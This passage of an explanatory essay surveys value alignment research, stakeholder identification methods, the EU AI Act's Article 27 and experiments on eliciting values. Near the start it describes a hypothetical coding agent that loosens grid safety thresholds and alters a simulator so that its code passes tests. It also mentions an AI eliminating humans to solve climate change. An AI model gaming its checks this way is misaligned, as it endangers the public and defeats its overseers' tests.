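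The theorem also assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one outcome is bad reveals nothing about any other. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. People routinely generalise, and someone who knows that a blackout in Leeds would be bad can work out that one in Bradford would be too. In an extension of the theorem, Marklund and colleagues group outcomes into clusters, with perfect generalisation within a cluster and none between clusters. They argue that the number of fallbacks may stay just as large, but their argument assumes that the outcomes within a cluster are either all attainable or all unattainable.

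For a designer, Marklund and colleagues' power grid example is more persuasive. An electricity company rewards a coding agent for reducing outages and passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. Marklund and colleagues say that designers can typically patch a failure once they have identified it, but that there are too many possible failures to list and exclude in advance.

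Their own suggestions don't require such a list. One is to limit how hard the system optimises, for instance by keeping its behaviour close to that of an earlier model or by stopping its training early. They prove that even an objective with very little information can then do better than random behaviour, as long as some random policies are better than others. In the ward, for example, starting from the schedule of two, four and six hours, moving just one hour from meals to medication raises the value from 5.86 to 5.97, even though the objective ignores meals. However, a restricted system also does less good where its objective is right.

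### Treating the objective as evidence

A designer could also have the system treat her objective as a clue to what she wants. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) applies this idea to a robot that has to cross a landscape. Its designer, Alice, expects grass and dirt paths, so she rewards the robot for reaching its target quickly and staying off the grass. She doesn't think of lava, so when the robot encounters some, its software gives the lava an arbitrary score and the robot may drive into it.

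Alice tested her reward function only in places without lava. There, a reward function that penalised lava would have produced exactly the same behaviour, so her choice says nothing about what she thinks of lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues turn this into a formula for how likely a designer is to choose a given proxy:

*P(proxy | true objective) ∝ exp(β × true value of the behaviour that the proxy produces in the training environment)*

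Here β stands for how good the designer is at choosing rewards. The robot starts with a range of possible true objectives and uses Bayes' rule to work out how likely each one is, given the proxy Alice chose. It then plans for the worst of the plausible ones. Some of these penalise lava heavily, so the robot goes around the lava.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method on simulated maps. The training map was 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, while the test maps also had 5 per cent lava. In the harder version, the robot had no label for lava and received only 50 numbers for each square, whose pattern depended on the terrain. When the reward was a direct function of those numbers, a cautious robot using the method still avoided the lava, but a robot that took the reward literally often didn't. Both did worse when a classifier first labelled every square as dirt, grass or target.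 The literal robot did worse because the classifier was fairly likely to label some of the lava as target. The cautious robot's inference was harder because the behaviour it reasoned from now depended on the classifier's labels, which aren't a simple weighted sum of the 50 numbers. It had to find a reward function that matched this behaviour and work out how uncertain to be about that function.

The method therefore handles something nobody thought of, but it still depends on the designer's choices. The 50 numbers have to differ between lava and dirt, and the range of possible objectives has to include something close to the true one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that if they had encoded the terrain as colour values, probably none of the simple reward functions they allowed would have come close. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) restates the requirement as having a prior, an initial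 set of probabilities over the possible true rewards, that can feasibly be updated. Caution also has a drawback, since a robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will also avoid an unexpected pot of gold.

Another weakness of inverse reward design is that it can misread things that were present during testing but that the designers overlooked. It protects against things that were absent, but it assumes that the proxy produced good behaviour in the training environment. Suppose a company tests a navigation app in a city where it sends cars down quiet residential streets, and nobody on the team considers the residents. The app would then treat the designers' choice of objective as evidence that such traffic is acceptable.

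### Objectives as incomplete contracts

Lawyers and economists have long dealt with incomplete instructions. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares a reward function to a contract between a principal, who wants something done, and an agent, who does it. A complete contract would specify what the agent receives for every action in every possible situation. Hardly anyone can write one. Even a seemingly complete agreement, such as one to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200, leaves out what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten.

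Many of the reasons contracts are incomplete also apply to AI. People can't think of every contingency, and thinking of more of them costs money. Contracts leave out what a court couldn't verify, much as designers leave out rewards that no known technique can implement. Some gaps in contracts are deliberate, because both sides expect to know more later and plan to renegotiate. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misspecified rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable", and that researchers should therefore study how to design well with incomplete rewards.

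One lesson from economics is that stronger incentives for measurable goals may harm goals that can't be measured. If a school pays teachers by test scores, they may spend less time on creative problem-solving, so a fixed salary can be better. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that a self-driving car may likewise need a weaker reward for speed to cooperate with other drivers. The analogy is incomplete because a teacher on a fixed salary may still care about creativity, while a car with a weaker reward for speed has no incentive to cooperate unless its designers add one.

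Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's main example is a robot that learns to carry boxes across an empty room. Later, a vase stands in its path. The robot is rewarded for carrying boxes and not penalized for breaking things, so it knocks the vase over. A human worker with the same terms in her contract would walk around it, because she knows her employer could charge her for the vase or fire her, and she might feel ashamed. Law and custom add *implied terms* to her contract. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution to alignment will similarly need to draw on such outside norms.

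They consider building a community's norms into the machine as impossible as writing a complete contract, because norms vary too much with the situation. If the boxes contain medical equipment for trauma patients, nobody cares about the vase, unless it is sacred and the patients believe that breaking it will anger the gods. The robot would have to work out on arrival which norms apply.

This would mean the designer doesn't have to foresee the vase, but she would still have to give the robot the means to perceive it, recognise that a norm might protect it and find out whose norms count. Implied terms also favour people whose interests law or custom already recognises. If through traffic is legal on a quiet street, its residents may have no implied term to rely on.

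### Whether alignment is the frame problem

A human worker notices the vase without being told to, and some philosophers think alignment is about this ability. Cannon, in *An Enactive Approach to Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence*, calls the broad frame problem "all but identical" with value alignment. His example is an AI system that solves climate change by eliminating humans, which solves the stated problem but not in the way that matters to us.

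Cannon draws on enactivism, a school of cognitive science that sees the mind as continuous with life. A cell has to keep rebuilding itself or die, so some substances matter to it and others don't. On this view, what is relevant to an organism follows from what it needs to survive, so nobody has to specify it. Cannon argues that what a being values depends on what is relevant to it, which depends on the kind of being it is, so AI systems would share our values if they were similar to us in kind. He suggests designing them with a body, an environment, tools that extend their reach and the precarious, self-maintaining existence of a living thing.

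The second step doesn't hold in general. Two thirsty animals at a small water hole fight because they agree completely about what is relevant. Cannon concedes that similarity doesn't guarantee alignment, since humans are very similar and still threaten each other with nuclear weapons. He also goes too far in equating the two problems. A con artist is excellent at noticing what matters to his victim, so a system could solve the frame problem and remain badly misaligned. Noticing what matters to people is necessary for acting on their values in unfamiliar situations, but it isn't sufficient.

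Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, also traces values to the needs of living things, but he draws nearly the opposite conclusion about machines. He describes values as "vicarious selectors", a term from the psychologist Donald Campbell. An animal's sense of taste, for example, makes it spit out a bitter berry before the poison can kill it. Values filter out most options before anyone has to examine them, which would explain how people avoid the fate of Dennett's robots. Heylighen argues that large language models pick up human values along with knowledge from their training text, and that this allows them to focus on what is relevant.

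Heylighen considers today's models safe in one respect, because they have no drive to preserve themselves. Cannon's proposal would give them one, or something close to it. If Heylighen is right that such a drive is dangerous, making AI more like a living thing could create a conflict of interest that today's models don't have.

Heylighen uses the frame problem against the *orthogonality thesis*, the claim that any level of intelligence can be combined with any goal. Without values to narrow the search, he argues, an intelligent system would face too many combinations to compute any realistic utility function. This is a good argument against computing a complete utility function, but the system in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem optimises a short, unrealistic one, which is much easier to compute. The harm comes from what that function leaves out. A system might also use human values to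 recognise what is relevant while pursuing some other goal, as the con artist does.

Heylighen is more convincing on why designers can't write down all the values. Someone buying a product may consider its price, safety, reliability, appearance, bulk and sustainability, and can always think of another criterion. Even with a fixed list of 24 criteria, the buyer couldn't say precisely how much each one counts. And we use most of our values without being aware of them.

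Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, adds that a system can make its own list of values outdated, because a fixed encoding of values will fit badly in situations that the system brings about. He calls this the *extended frame problem*. For example, designers may train a system to be transparent, that is, to explain its reasoning clearly. Later it becomes able to give clear and convincing explanations that don't reflect how it reached its answer. Similarly, a system may have to get users' consent before it acts, but users who come to trust it as they would a friend may agree to things they would otherwise have refused.

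Spizzirri argues that in both cases the concept has split in two, and that the designers couldn't have encoded a distinction that didn't exist yet. His examples don't quite support this. People have long distinguished a plausible excuse from the real reason, and free consent from consent under someone's influence. A designer could know both distinctions without realising that her system would make them matter. That is a failure of relevance, and asking a psychologist or a lawyer might have prevented it.

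Spizzirri's broader argument adds two older problems. Facts about what people choose don't settle what they ought to choose, and some values, such as liberty and equality, may have no common scale. He says the known workaround for each problem relies on something that another of the problems rules out. For instance, a designer can keep several objectives separate instead of forcing them onto one scale, but this works only while the objectives keep their meaning. In his view, the trap is closing a specification to revision. He doesn't claim to have proved that no fixed specification could work, and he accepts that fixed specifications are often adequate for tools with a limited task and outside monitoring.

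### Learning values instead of listing them

The computer scientist Stuart Russell thinks designers shouldn't try to put values into machines. Cannon quotes three principles from Russell's 2019 work: the machine's only objective is to realise human preferences, it is initially uncertain what these are, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour. Russell expects such a machine to ask for permission, act cautiously when guidance is unclear and let people switch it off.

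If this works, designers don't need a full list of values. A system that learns from behaviour can pick up preferences that nobody has put into words, including the implicit ones that Heylighen thinks we can't formulate. Marklund and colleagues point out that their bound applies to objectives that designers fix in advance. A system that keeps learning can also correct itself by getting feedback as it acts, asking about outcomes it is unsure of and finding clues in its surroundings. They leave open when this would be enough to avert catastrophe.

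Uncertainty helps only with possibilities the system can consider. If its model can't represent help at meals, it won't be uncertain about meals and won't ask about them. Cannon makes the related point that Russell's approach may stop a machine from acting recklessly on an objective it doesn't understand, but doesn't guarantee that the machine will ever understand the objective better.

Behaviour is also ambiguous. Spizzirri notes that a person's preference for one answer over another may express a deep conviction, a whim or a misunderstanding, and the recorded choice looks the same in each case. Scheduling software might learn from the rosters of a ward where relatives help patients eat. It would find that nurses spend almost no time on meals and might infer that meals don't matter. If it were then used on a ward with few visitors, it would make the same omission as the software with the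 incomplete objective, although nobody had written an objective for it. More rosters from the first ward wouldn't correct this. The designer would have to know about the relatives, or have the system ask someone who does.

Someone also has to decide whose behaviour the system learns from. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) separates misalignment into three kinds, concerning objectives, information and principals. A system with a perfect objective may still produce results that nobody can check, or it may perform well and openly for one group at the expense of another. Learning from users doesn't fix the last kind of misalignment if the people harmed aren't users, as with the residents of the quiet street. LaCroix's example is predictive policing, where biased arrest records serve as the proxy and the communities most affected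 have the least opportunity to correct the model.

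## Finding the people who are affected

The people a system harms often aren't its users, so a designer can't find them by checking who has an account. She can work through these steps instead:

1. State what the system is for and where people will use it.
2. List the direct stakeholders, who will use the system or its output.
3. List the indirect stakeholders, whom it will affect in other ways.
4. Ask everyone found so far to name others.
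5. Decide whom to involve, and how much say to give them.

Listing the people an AI system affects mostly takes patience. Deciding whom to involve is harder, because the list tends to grow until it includes nearly everybody, and teams often leave out people they know about.

### Drawing up the list

Researchers have developed *value sensitive design* since the mid-1990s to account for human values throughout the design of a technology. Friedman, Hendry and Borning (2017) describe 14 of its methods in *A Survey of Value Sensitive Design Methods*, beginning with direct and indirect stakeholder analysis. They ask designers to justify involving the groups that a technology is likely to affect most, and add that the reasons for leaving a group out can be equally important.

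Designers start with the system's purpose and setting because these determine who the stakeholders are. *Methods*, a teaching chapter on technology policy, describes an electronic health record that medical staff and insurers can open but patients can't. Its direct stakeholders are doctors, nurses, insurers, medical researchers and government regulators. Patients are only indirect stakeholders, although an error in the record could lead to the wrong treatment. If the designers let patients read their records, patients become direct stakeholders and their families remain indirect ones. So the label depends on how the designers build the system and doesn't measure how much a person has at stake.

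Two kinds of indirect stakeholder are common. A *bystander* encounters a technology unexpectedly, like a commuter who ends up in a street photographer's picture. A *data subject* is someone about whom a system collects data, such as a driver whose number plate a police camera reads. *Methods* also counts some non-humans as stakeholders, including killer whales disturbed by boat noise. *Challenges*, an online guide to value sensitive design, adds people who lack access to the technology because of its cost, their education, missing infrastructure or censorship. For example, if a doctor's surgery takes bookings only through an app, a list of the app's users will leave out patients without smartphones.

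Asking people to look at a system from more than one position helps designers find who it affects. In a study of phone apps for keeping track of teenagers, Czeskis and colleagues asked participants to imagine being a parent who uses such an app, and then being the parent of the tracked teenager's friend. The second parent never chose the app, but it may still record what her child says to the tracked teenager.

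A person can also belong to several groups. *Value Sensitive Design*, an earlier guide by Friedman, Kahn and Borning, mentions an urban planner who uses a simulation to compare transport plans for the area she lives in. She is a direct stakeholder at work and an indirect one at home. Designers often represent a group of users with an invented individual, called a *persona*. Because one person can have both roles, Friedman, Kahn and Borning let one persona represent several groups. They also warn that personas tend to produce stereotypes, because each needs a set of attributes that seem to belong together.

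A team can start by brainstorming a list of the people affected, and some teams now have a language model draft it. For a substantial project, *Methods* suggests reading research, the press and online message boards, and interviewing stakeholders. The interviews matter because a brainstormed list includes only people the team already had in mind.

### Asking people to name others

Suppose a housing association wants software that reads tenants' repair requests and decides which jobs to do first. Its managers can easily name the tenants, their own staff and the repairs contractor. If they ask the contractor's plumber, he may mention lodgers who rent a room from a tenant without permission. The lodgers live with the same leaks as the tenants but never report them, because they could lose the room if they did.

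In software engineering, Lim, Quercia and Finkelstein (2010) turned this kind of referral into a method called StakeNet, which they tried on a university's project to replace its systems for building access, library services and identity cards. They asked known stakeholders to recommend other people and roles, asked those people to do the same, and treated the recommendations as links in a social network. They then prioritized the stakeholders using measures of their position in the network.

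Referral only reaches people whom somebody in the chain knows and is willing to mention. If the association starts with five managers who all name each other, it will soon stop getting new names, but only because the managers know the same people. Starting with a manager, a plumber and a tenant would make this less likely. The association should also ask what kinds of people are affected rather than ask for names, at least where naming a lodger could get her evicted.

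Referrals are more useful for finding affected people than for ranking them by how much they have at stake. Someone whom many colleagues recommend may simply be well known in the organisation, and a lodger mentioned only by a plumber may have more at stake.

### Where to draw the line

*Value Sensitive Design* acknowledges that one could probably claim every human as an indirect stakeholder in some designs. Its rule of thumb is to give priority to indirect stakeholders who are strongly affected and to large groups that are somewhat affected. This is sensible, but the designer has to estimate how strongly the system affects people before she has spoken to them. The rule also gives her no way to compare ten people who might lose their homes with ten thousand who might wait an extra day for a repair. *Challenges* suggests that a minority's values may have to come first if the system affects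 that minority severely, and gives the example of historically disadvantaged groups and surveillance technology.

*Challenges* also tells designers to filter out stakeholders whose goals are illegal or unethical, such as cyber criminals who oppose security measures and dictatorships that encryption prevents from spying. Lock designers don't need to give burglars a say, but legality depends on who makes the law, and a dissident who uses encryption may be breaking the dictatorship's rules. In the housing example, the test might exclude the lodgers, who are there without permission. It would be safer to exclude the aim rather than the person. Designers can then disregard a thief's wish to steal while still considering his interest in a safe home. They also need to know how thieves behave.

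People outside value sensitive design have proposed other rules. The management scholars Mitchell, Agle and Wood (1997), in *Toward a theory of stakeholder identification and salience*, set out to explain which stakeholders managers pay attention to. They name three attributes:

- *Power* is the ability to make an organisation do something it otherwise wouldn't.
- *Legitimacy* means that people regard the claim or relationship as proper.
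- *Urgency* means that the claim is important to the person making it and can't wait.

The more of these attributes managers see in a stakeholder, the higher the priority they give it, and someone with none of them isn't a stakeholder at all. Mitchell, Agle and Wood call this priority *salience*, a meaning unrelated to the patterns that Kuilman and colleagues use the word for. Their theory describes what managers do, so a designer who uses it to decide whom she ought to include will overlook the same people that managers do.

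In his work on *critical systems heuristics* in the 1980s, the planning theorist Werner Ulrich argued that every plan rests on *boundary judgements*, decisions about which people and facts count as inside the problem. He wrote twelve questions to expose the blind spots in these judgements. A planner answers each question twice, once for how things are and once for how they ought to be, and any difference between the answers gives people something to debate. For example, whose interests does the plan serve, and whose should it serve? Who speaks for the people who will live with the consequences but have no part in the planning, and who should?

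Democratic theorists have a more inclusive rule, the *all-affected principle*, which gives a say to everyone whose interests a decision affects. The usual objection is that the principle is circular, because it is supposed to settle who makes a decision, but nobody can tell whom the decision will affect until they know what it is. Goodin (2007), in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives*, concluded that the principle should cover everyone whom any possible decision might affect, which is nearly everybody. Stakeholder analysis has the same result when it has no rule for stopping.

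The three rules produce different lists for the housing association. Suppose a tenants' union is threatening to sue over damp, and a local newspaper is about to publish an article about it. The contractor could give up its contract. Some tenants seldom complain, and the managers don't know about the lodgers. Other people are on a waiting list for a flat.

| Group | Attributes the managers see | Ought to be involved (Ulrich) | All-affected principle |
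|---|---|---|---|
| Tenants' union | Power, legitimacy, urgency | Yes | Yes |
| Repairs contractor | Power, legitimacy | Yes | Yes |
| Local newspaper | Power, urgency | No | No |
| Tenants who seldom complain | Legitimacy | Yes | Yes |
| Lodgers | None | Yes, through someone who speaks for them | Yes |
| People on the waiting list | None | No | Depends on the decision |

If the managers listen to anyone with at least two of the attributes, they will hear from the union, the contractor and the newspaper. The newspaper is included because it can embarrass them, although the order of the repairs doesn't affect its interests. The tenants who seldom complain may have the worst damp in the building, but the managers see no urgency because nobody has told them about it.

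The answers under Ulrich's heading assume that the software ought to serve the people who live in the flats now. Someone who thinks it ought to serve anyone in need of housing would add the people on the waiting list. Ulrich's questions don't settle this disagreement, but the managers would at least have to state which view they hold.

The waiting list also illustrates the circularity. The software has little effect on people who are waiting if it ranks repairs only in occupied flats, but if it also ranks repairs in empty flats, it partly determines how soon they can move in. So the association has to decide what the software will cover before it knows whether to consult the people waiting, although they might have wanted a say in that decision.

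This problem is less serious for a designer than for a theory of democracy. She can sketch a few versions of the system, work out whom each would affect, talk to some of those people and revise the sketches. She can also learn from people without giving each of them a vote. The all-affected principle is therefore useful while she is still searching for affected people, even though it is too broad for deciding whom to invite. Mitchell, Agle and Wood's theory is useful as a warning, because her organisation is likely to overlook people who have few of the theory's attributes.

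### How much say to give them

Inviting people to take part can mean anything from informing them to giving them a share in the decision. In *Secondary Stakeholders in AI*, Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor (2025) describe participation as a ladder with three rungs, adapted from Sherry Arnstein's 1969 scheme for civic life. On the first rung, people have enough information to decide whether to take part. On the second, they can agree or refuse without coercion. On the third, they have *agency*, meaning that they can shape both the outcome and their own participation. Ajmani and colleagues hold that each rung depends on the ones below it.

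In the housing example, tenants would be on the lowest rung if a notice in the stairwell explained the software. They would be on the middle rung if each could choose to have a member of staff rank her request instead, and on the top rung if tenants helped to set the priorities. The middle rung is a problem here because all the requests are in one queue, so a tenant who refuses the software still waits longer whenever it moves a neighbour ahead of her. In a shared system like this, people may have to exercise agency through representatives even though not everyone has consented, which doesn't fit the strict order of the ladder.

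Representatives are also necessary for people who can't easily speak for themselves. *Value Sensitive Design* mentions children and the elderly, and recommends advocates if members of the group can't take part. It also notes that using a system doesn't give people control over it. An assembly-line worker may use a system all day but have no influence on how it works, and he may not say what he thinks of it if his manager is in the room.

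Friedman, Harbers and colleagues (2021) concede in *Eight grand challenges for value sensitive design from the 2016 Lorentz workshop* that the theory and projects of value sensitive design have not directly addressed power. Many projects assumed that the research team, the organisation's policies or the law would support doing the right thing. Friedman and colleagues also point out that researchers themselves have power, because they decide which stakeholders to hear, in what order and how. Even a designer who has identified every group can still choose to consult the most agreeable member of each.

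Ajmani and colleagues interviewed 12 researchers, developers, activists and data workers for about an hour each about their experience of AI. They were studying *secondary stakeholders*, whom they define as people who influence AI systems broadly but have no direct contract with one. One example is the Reddit moderators who made more than 8,000 forums private in protest at the company's data deals with AI firms. From the interviews, they describe three types of stakeholder: the reluctant data contributor, the unsupported activist and the well-intentioned practitioner. Data contributors often become part of AI systems without consenting, while practitioners try to arrange meaningful participation on other people's behalf. The roles can overlap, and one woman became an activist after a frustrating time as a data worker.

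These interviews are informative about people who already know that AI concerns them. Ajmani and colleagues recruited through researchers' Slack groups, advocacy mailing lists and moderators' forums, where they were unlikely to find anyone who didn't know this. Their definition also requires a person to influence AI, so it leaves out the residents of a quiet street affected by a navigation app, although they count as indirect stakeholders in value sensitive design.

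### Not knowing and not asking

A team can fail a group by not knowing that the system affects them, or by knowing and not asking them. The housing managers fail the lodgers in the first way. If the plumber tells the managers about the lodgers and they go ahead without consulting anyone on the lodgers' behalf, they also fail the lodgers in the second way. Better search methods help only with the first failure.

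*Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (Kallina, Bohné and Singh, 2025) reviewed 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations, including the OECD, UNESCO and Amnesty International, to see why they recommend involving stakeholders. In these documents, 26 of the organisations recommend it to redistribute decision-making power, 26 to better understand the setting in which people will use the system, and 22 to better anticipate risks.

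Kallina and colleagues then surveyed 130 AI practitioners and interviewed ten of them. Most of the survey questions were about one particular system that the respondent had worked on. The commonest reasons for involving stakeholders were to understand their needs (58 per cent) and their concerns (52 per cent), followed by usability (48 per cent). Only 11 per cent wanted to give agency to the people the system affected. The practitioners mostly consulted typical end-users (58 per cent) and domain experts (23 per cent). The contrast was greatest for people who don't use the system:

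| Group | Respondents who said the system affected it | Respondents who involved it |
|---|---|---|
| Affected non-users | 32% | 11% |
| General public | 28% | 4% |

The 4 per cent and the 28 per cent may not be the same respondents, so Kallina and colleagues also tested whether practitioners were more likely to involve a group if they expected the system to affect it. They found no significant difference for any group. Of those who expected the system to affect the public, 8 per cent involved the public, compared with 2 per cent of the others. For non-users the figures were 14 and 9 per cent.

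These percentages represent very few people. Of the 37 respondents who thought their system affected the public, three had involved the public, as had two of the other 93. Of the 42 who expected an effect on non-users, six had involved them. With so few cases, the tests could easily have missed a real difference, so they don't show that expected impact is irrelevant. Regardless of the tests, the large majority of respondents who expected their system to affect the public or non-users had not involved the people they thought it affected.

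Developers seem to know that their systems affect the public but not consult it, although the survey may exaggerate this. Some respondents may have thought of the public only when they saw "the general public" among the possible answers. Some systems may also affect the public so slightly that developers didn't need to consult it. The survey can't measure how often developers are unaware of an affected group, because a developer of hiring software who had never thought about rejected applicants would also leave them out of her answer.

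The interviews help explain why practitioners don't ask. Eight of the ten said what they learned from stakeholders could conflict with their organisation's commercial interests, and seven said it could conflict with the beliefs of managers or colleagues. One had identified significant risks to a vulnerable group and found that management cared only about the company's reputation. He described management's attitude as "when it's bad press and it's gonna affect our numbers, we'll do a bit". This is close to what Mitchell, Agle and Wood would predict, since the vulnerable group gets attention only when somebody with power takes up its cause.

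Respondents to the survey most often said that developers (44 per cent), senior executives (35 per cent) or the legal team (35 per cent) decided whom to involve. They named user-experience researchers, whose job includes talking to users, only 9 per cent of the time.

It also matters when designers consult people. The most common methods were testing prototypes (42 per cent) and testing usability (41 per cent), which usually happen after the main objective is fixed. None of the interviewees described working out a system's objective with its users or with affected non-users. A tenant who tries a prototype of the repairs software can say that a button is hard to find, but by then it is late to suggest that damp should count for more than broken lifts. Some public bodies consult affected people earlier, as Amsterdam did when it asked welfare recipients about software for checking benefit applications.

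The survey's percentages are not estimates for the whole industry. Kallina and colleagues recruited 99 of the 130 respondents through Prolific, a website for finding research participants, and the rest through their own online networks. Of the respondents, 82 per cent were men, 84 per cent lived in Europe and 78 per cent had at most three years' experience of creating AI systems. The recruitment material mentioned stakeholder involvement, which probably attracted people who were interested in it, so practice elsewhere may be worse. But the survey may also have missed some consultations, because junior staff may not know about those a colleague carried out.

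### What EU law requires

Article 27 of the EU's AI Act makes some organisations write down whom a system will affect. It applies to *deployers*, which use an AI system, not the providers that develop it. Before first using a high-risk system, public bodies and private companies that provide public services must assess its impact on fundamental rights. This duty also covers organisations that use AI to judge people's creditworthiness or to assess risks and set prices for life and health insurance. High-risk systems for critical infrastructure are exempt.

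The assessment has to include:

- the processes in which the deployer will use the system
- how long and how often it will use it
- the categories of people and groups that the system is likely to affect in that setting
- the specific risks of harm to them
- the arrangements for human oversight
- what the deployer will do if the risks materialise, including how people can complain

The deployer must then notify the authority that supervises the market. Article 27 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems in an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date is for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. Article 27 concerns the Act's separate list of sensitive uses, such as benefits and credit,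 so it will apply from 2 December 2027.

Article 27 mainly addresses the problem that deployers may not know whom a system will affect. A deployer that has to name the affected groups is more likely to think of them, and a regulator can see which groups it has left out. But the article doesn't oblige the deployer to speak to any of these groups. The Act's preamble only suggests that deployers could, where appropriate, involve the groups' representatives in gathering information. The duty also comes late, because the developers have usually settled the objective and the data by the time a deployer is about to use the system.

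Kallina and colleagues propose an assessment at the start of development, in which a company would have to report how it agreed on the system's objective with affected communities. They think legal pressure could work, since practitioners who involved stakeholders for legal reasons ranked those reasons highly. Their comparison of industries suggests that the wording of such a law would matter. Developers of systems for regulated industries were more likely than others to involve their legal team (59 against 29 per cent) and outside risk assessors (17 against 2 per cent). They also involved affected non-users more often (17 against 5 per cent), but that difference was not significant after correction for the number of comparisons. They involved the general public about as rarely as other developers did (3 against 5 per cent).

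## Finding the values at stake and turning them into requirements

Once a designer knows whom her system affects, she has to find out what matters to those people and turn it into something that engineers can build and test. She can start from an existing list of values or ask people open questions. The two approaches miss different things, so it makes sense to use both. She then has to make several choices to turn a value like "privacy" into a working feature.

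### Lists and open questions

*Value Sensitive Design* lists 13 values that are often at stake in computer systems: human welfare, property, privacy, freedom from bias, universal usability, trust, autonomy, informed consent, accountability, courtesy, a sense of identity, calmness and environmental sustainability. It briefly defines each one. Privacy, for example, is a person's claim or right to determine what information about herself can reach others. Friedman, Kahn and Borning meant the list as a prompt and warn that it is incomplete. They name loyalty, humour and musicality among the many values they left out. They took most of the 13 from two traditions in moral philosophy, one concerned with duties and the other with consequences.

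According to Friedman and colleagues' article on the field's open challenges, Le Dantec, Poole and Wyche objected in *Values as Lived Experience* (2009) that such a list makes the values on it seem more important than others. An interviewer who arrives with 13 headings is likely to sort whatever she hears under them. If a tenant says it is humiliating to describe her mouldy bathroom to yet another stranger, the interviewer may file this under courtesy and ask for politer messages, when the tenant was talking about dignity. Fieldwork also exposed gaps in the list. Burmeister, Weckert and Williamson studied older people in Australia and proposed adding freedom.

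Knowing that everyone shares a value helps a designer little until she knows what form it takes locally. *Value Sensitive Design* gives the example of Inuit families, who used conventions to secure some privacy in igloos without separate rooms. Borning had helped write the approach's original list of values. In *Next steps for value sensitive design*, Borning and Muller (2012) proposed moderating the approach's claims about universal values and putting its lists in context.

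Open questions also miss some values, because people don't mention everything they care about. According to *Value Sensitive Design*, asking someone directly what privacy means to her is often not enough, since people use many concepts that they can't reflect on. It recommends asking about a hypothetical situation, an everyday event or something the person has just done, and then asking why. In its example, an elderly woman dislikes a video system that would let her family check on her. Asked why, she says she doesn't mind them knowing that she has visitors, so that they don't worry about her being alone, but she doesn't want them to know who the visitors are. Asked why again, she says she might have a new friend, which is none of their business. Her answers give the designer a more useful distinction than the word "privacy" would have.

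But the interviewer had to bring up the video system. People can't object to an effect they have never heard of, and in experiments they have failed to list many goals they recognised as important once shown them. Testing whether a system is easy to use doesn't fill this gap either. *Value Sensitive Design* borrows an example from the usability expert Jakob Nielsen of a program that looks for fraud by asking unemployment benefit claimants many personal questions and checking their answers for inconsistencies. Claimants could find the program very easy to use and still consider it an invasion of privacy.

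People who have just read a list tend to answer in its terms, so a designer who uses both approaches should ask her open questions first and then use the list to check for anything nobody mentioned.

### Whether people's values are the right ones

Suppose a housing association surveys its tenants about software for ranking repairs, and most say that recent immigrants should wait longest. Their answers don't make nationality a good reason to delay a repair. The philosopher Noëmi Manders-Huits objected in 2011 that value sensitive design leaves this gap between what people value and what ought to count, and concluded that designers also need an ethical theory to justify their choice of values.

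This raises the question of which ethical theory to use. Utilitarians judge an act by how much good it does overall, deontologists by whether it respects duties that hold for everyone, and virtue ethicists by the character it expresses. Picking one theory already partly decides which values the designer will count. It also lets her overrule people by calling any value she dislikes a mere preference.

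Her safest course is probably to treat what people say as evidence of what matters, and to use moral theory to question that evidence. If she sets aside a value that tenants expressed, she owes them a reason they could dispute. In the survey example the reason is easy to give, because a leak does the same damage whatever the tenant's nationality.

### An experiment with three ethical theories

Moral theories can also help designers think of values in the first place. In *The Power of Ethics*, Bednar and Spiekermann (2023) compared using moral theories this way with ordinary product planning. They collected 54 sets of answers from 71 master's students in information systems. Twelve students worked on an app for bike couriers, 24 on a smart teddy bear and 35, in 18 teams, on a telemedicine service.

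After about six hours of lectures on innovation planning, the students drew up a *product roadmap*, a plan of features based on technical trends, competitors and what customers presumably need. Several weeks later, after six hours on the three theories, they analysed the same product again. First they listed benefits and harms to stakeholders (utilitarianism), then effects on people's character (virtue ethics), and finally principles of their own that the product might undermine or ought to support (deontology). Bednar and Spiekermann counted an idea only the first time a participant or team had it, so ideas repeated from the roadmap didn't count again.

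| Average per participant or team | Product roadmap | New with the three theories |
|---|---|---|
| Possible harms | 0 | 10.0 |
| Stakeholder groups mentioned | 2.3 | 4.9 |
| Ideas about values | 5.4 | 17.8 |
| Classes of value covered | 2.1 | 4.3 |

The type of value also changed. In the roadmaps, 62 per cent of the ideas about values were technical, such as ease of use and IT security. With the theories, technical values fell to 5 per cent, and 51 per cent concerned individuals, for instance their free time or control over their work. Students also asked questions that feature plans would rarely include, such as whether a child who always has a digital companion will have less courage without it.

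The comparison favours the theories in several ways. Every student did the roadmap first, so by the second task they knew the product better and had attended more lectures. Bednar and Spiekermann acknowledge that they didn't randomise the order, and removing repeated ideas doesn't correct for these advantages. The second task also consisted of three analyses, so its 17.8 ideas amount to 5.9 per analysis, barely more than the roadmap's 5.4. The utilitarian analysis alone produced 9.3, but it came first of the three, when fewer ideas had been used up, and the deontological analysis produced only 2.5.

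The instructions most clearly affected the number of harms people listed, because the utilitarian task asked for harms and the roadmap didn't. That makes the comparison a poor test of moral philosophy, but it still shows that people who could think of ten harms when asked wrote down none while planning a product in the usual way. Asking a third group to write a roadmap and then simply list what could go wrong would show how much of the gain comes from the theories.

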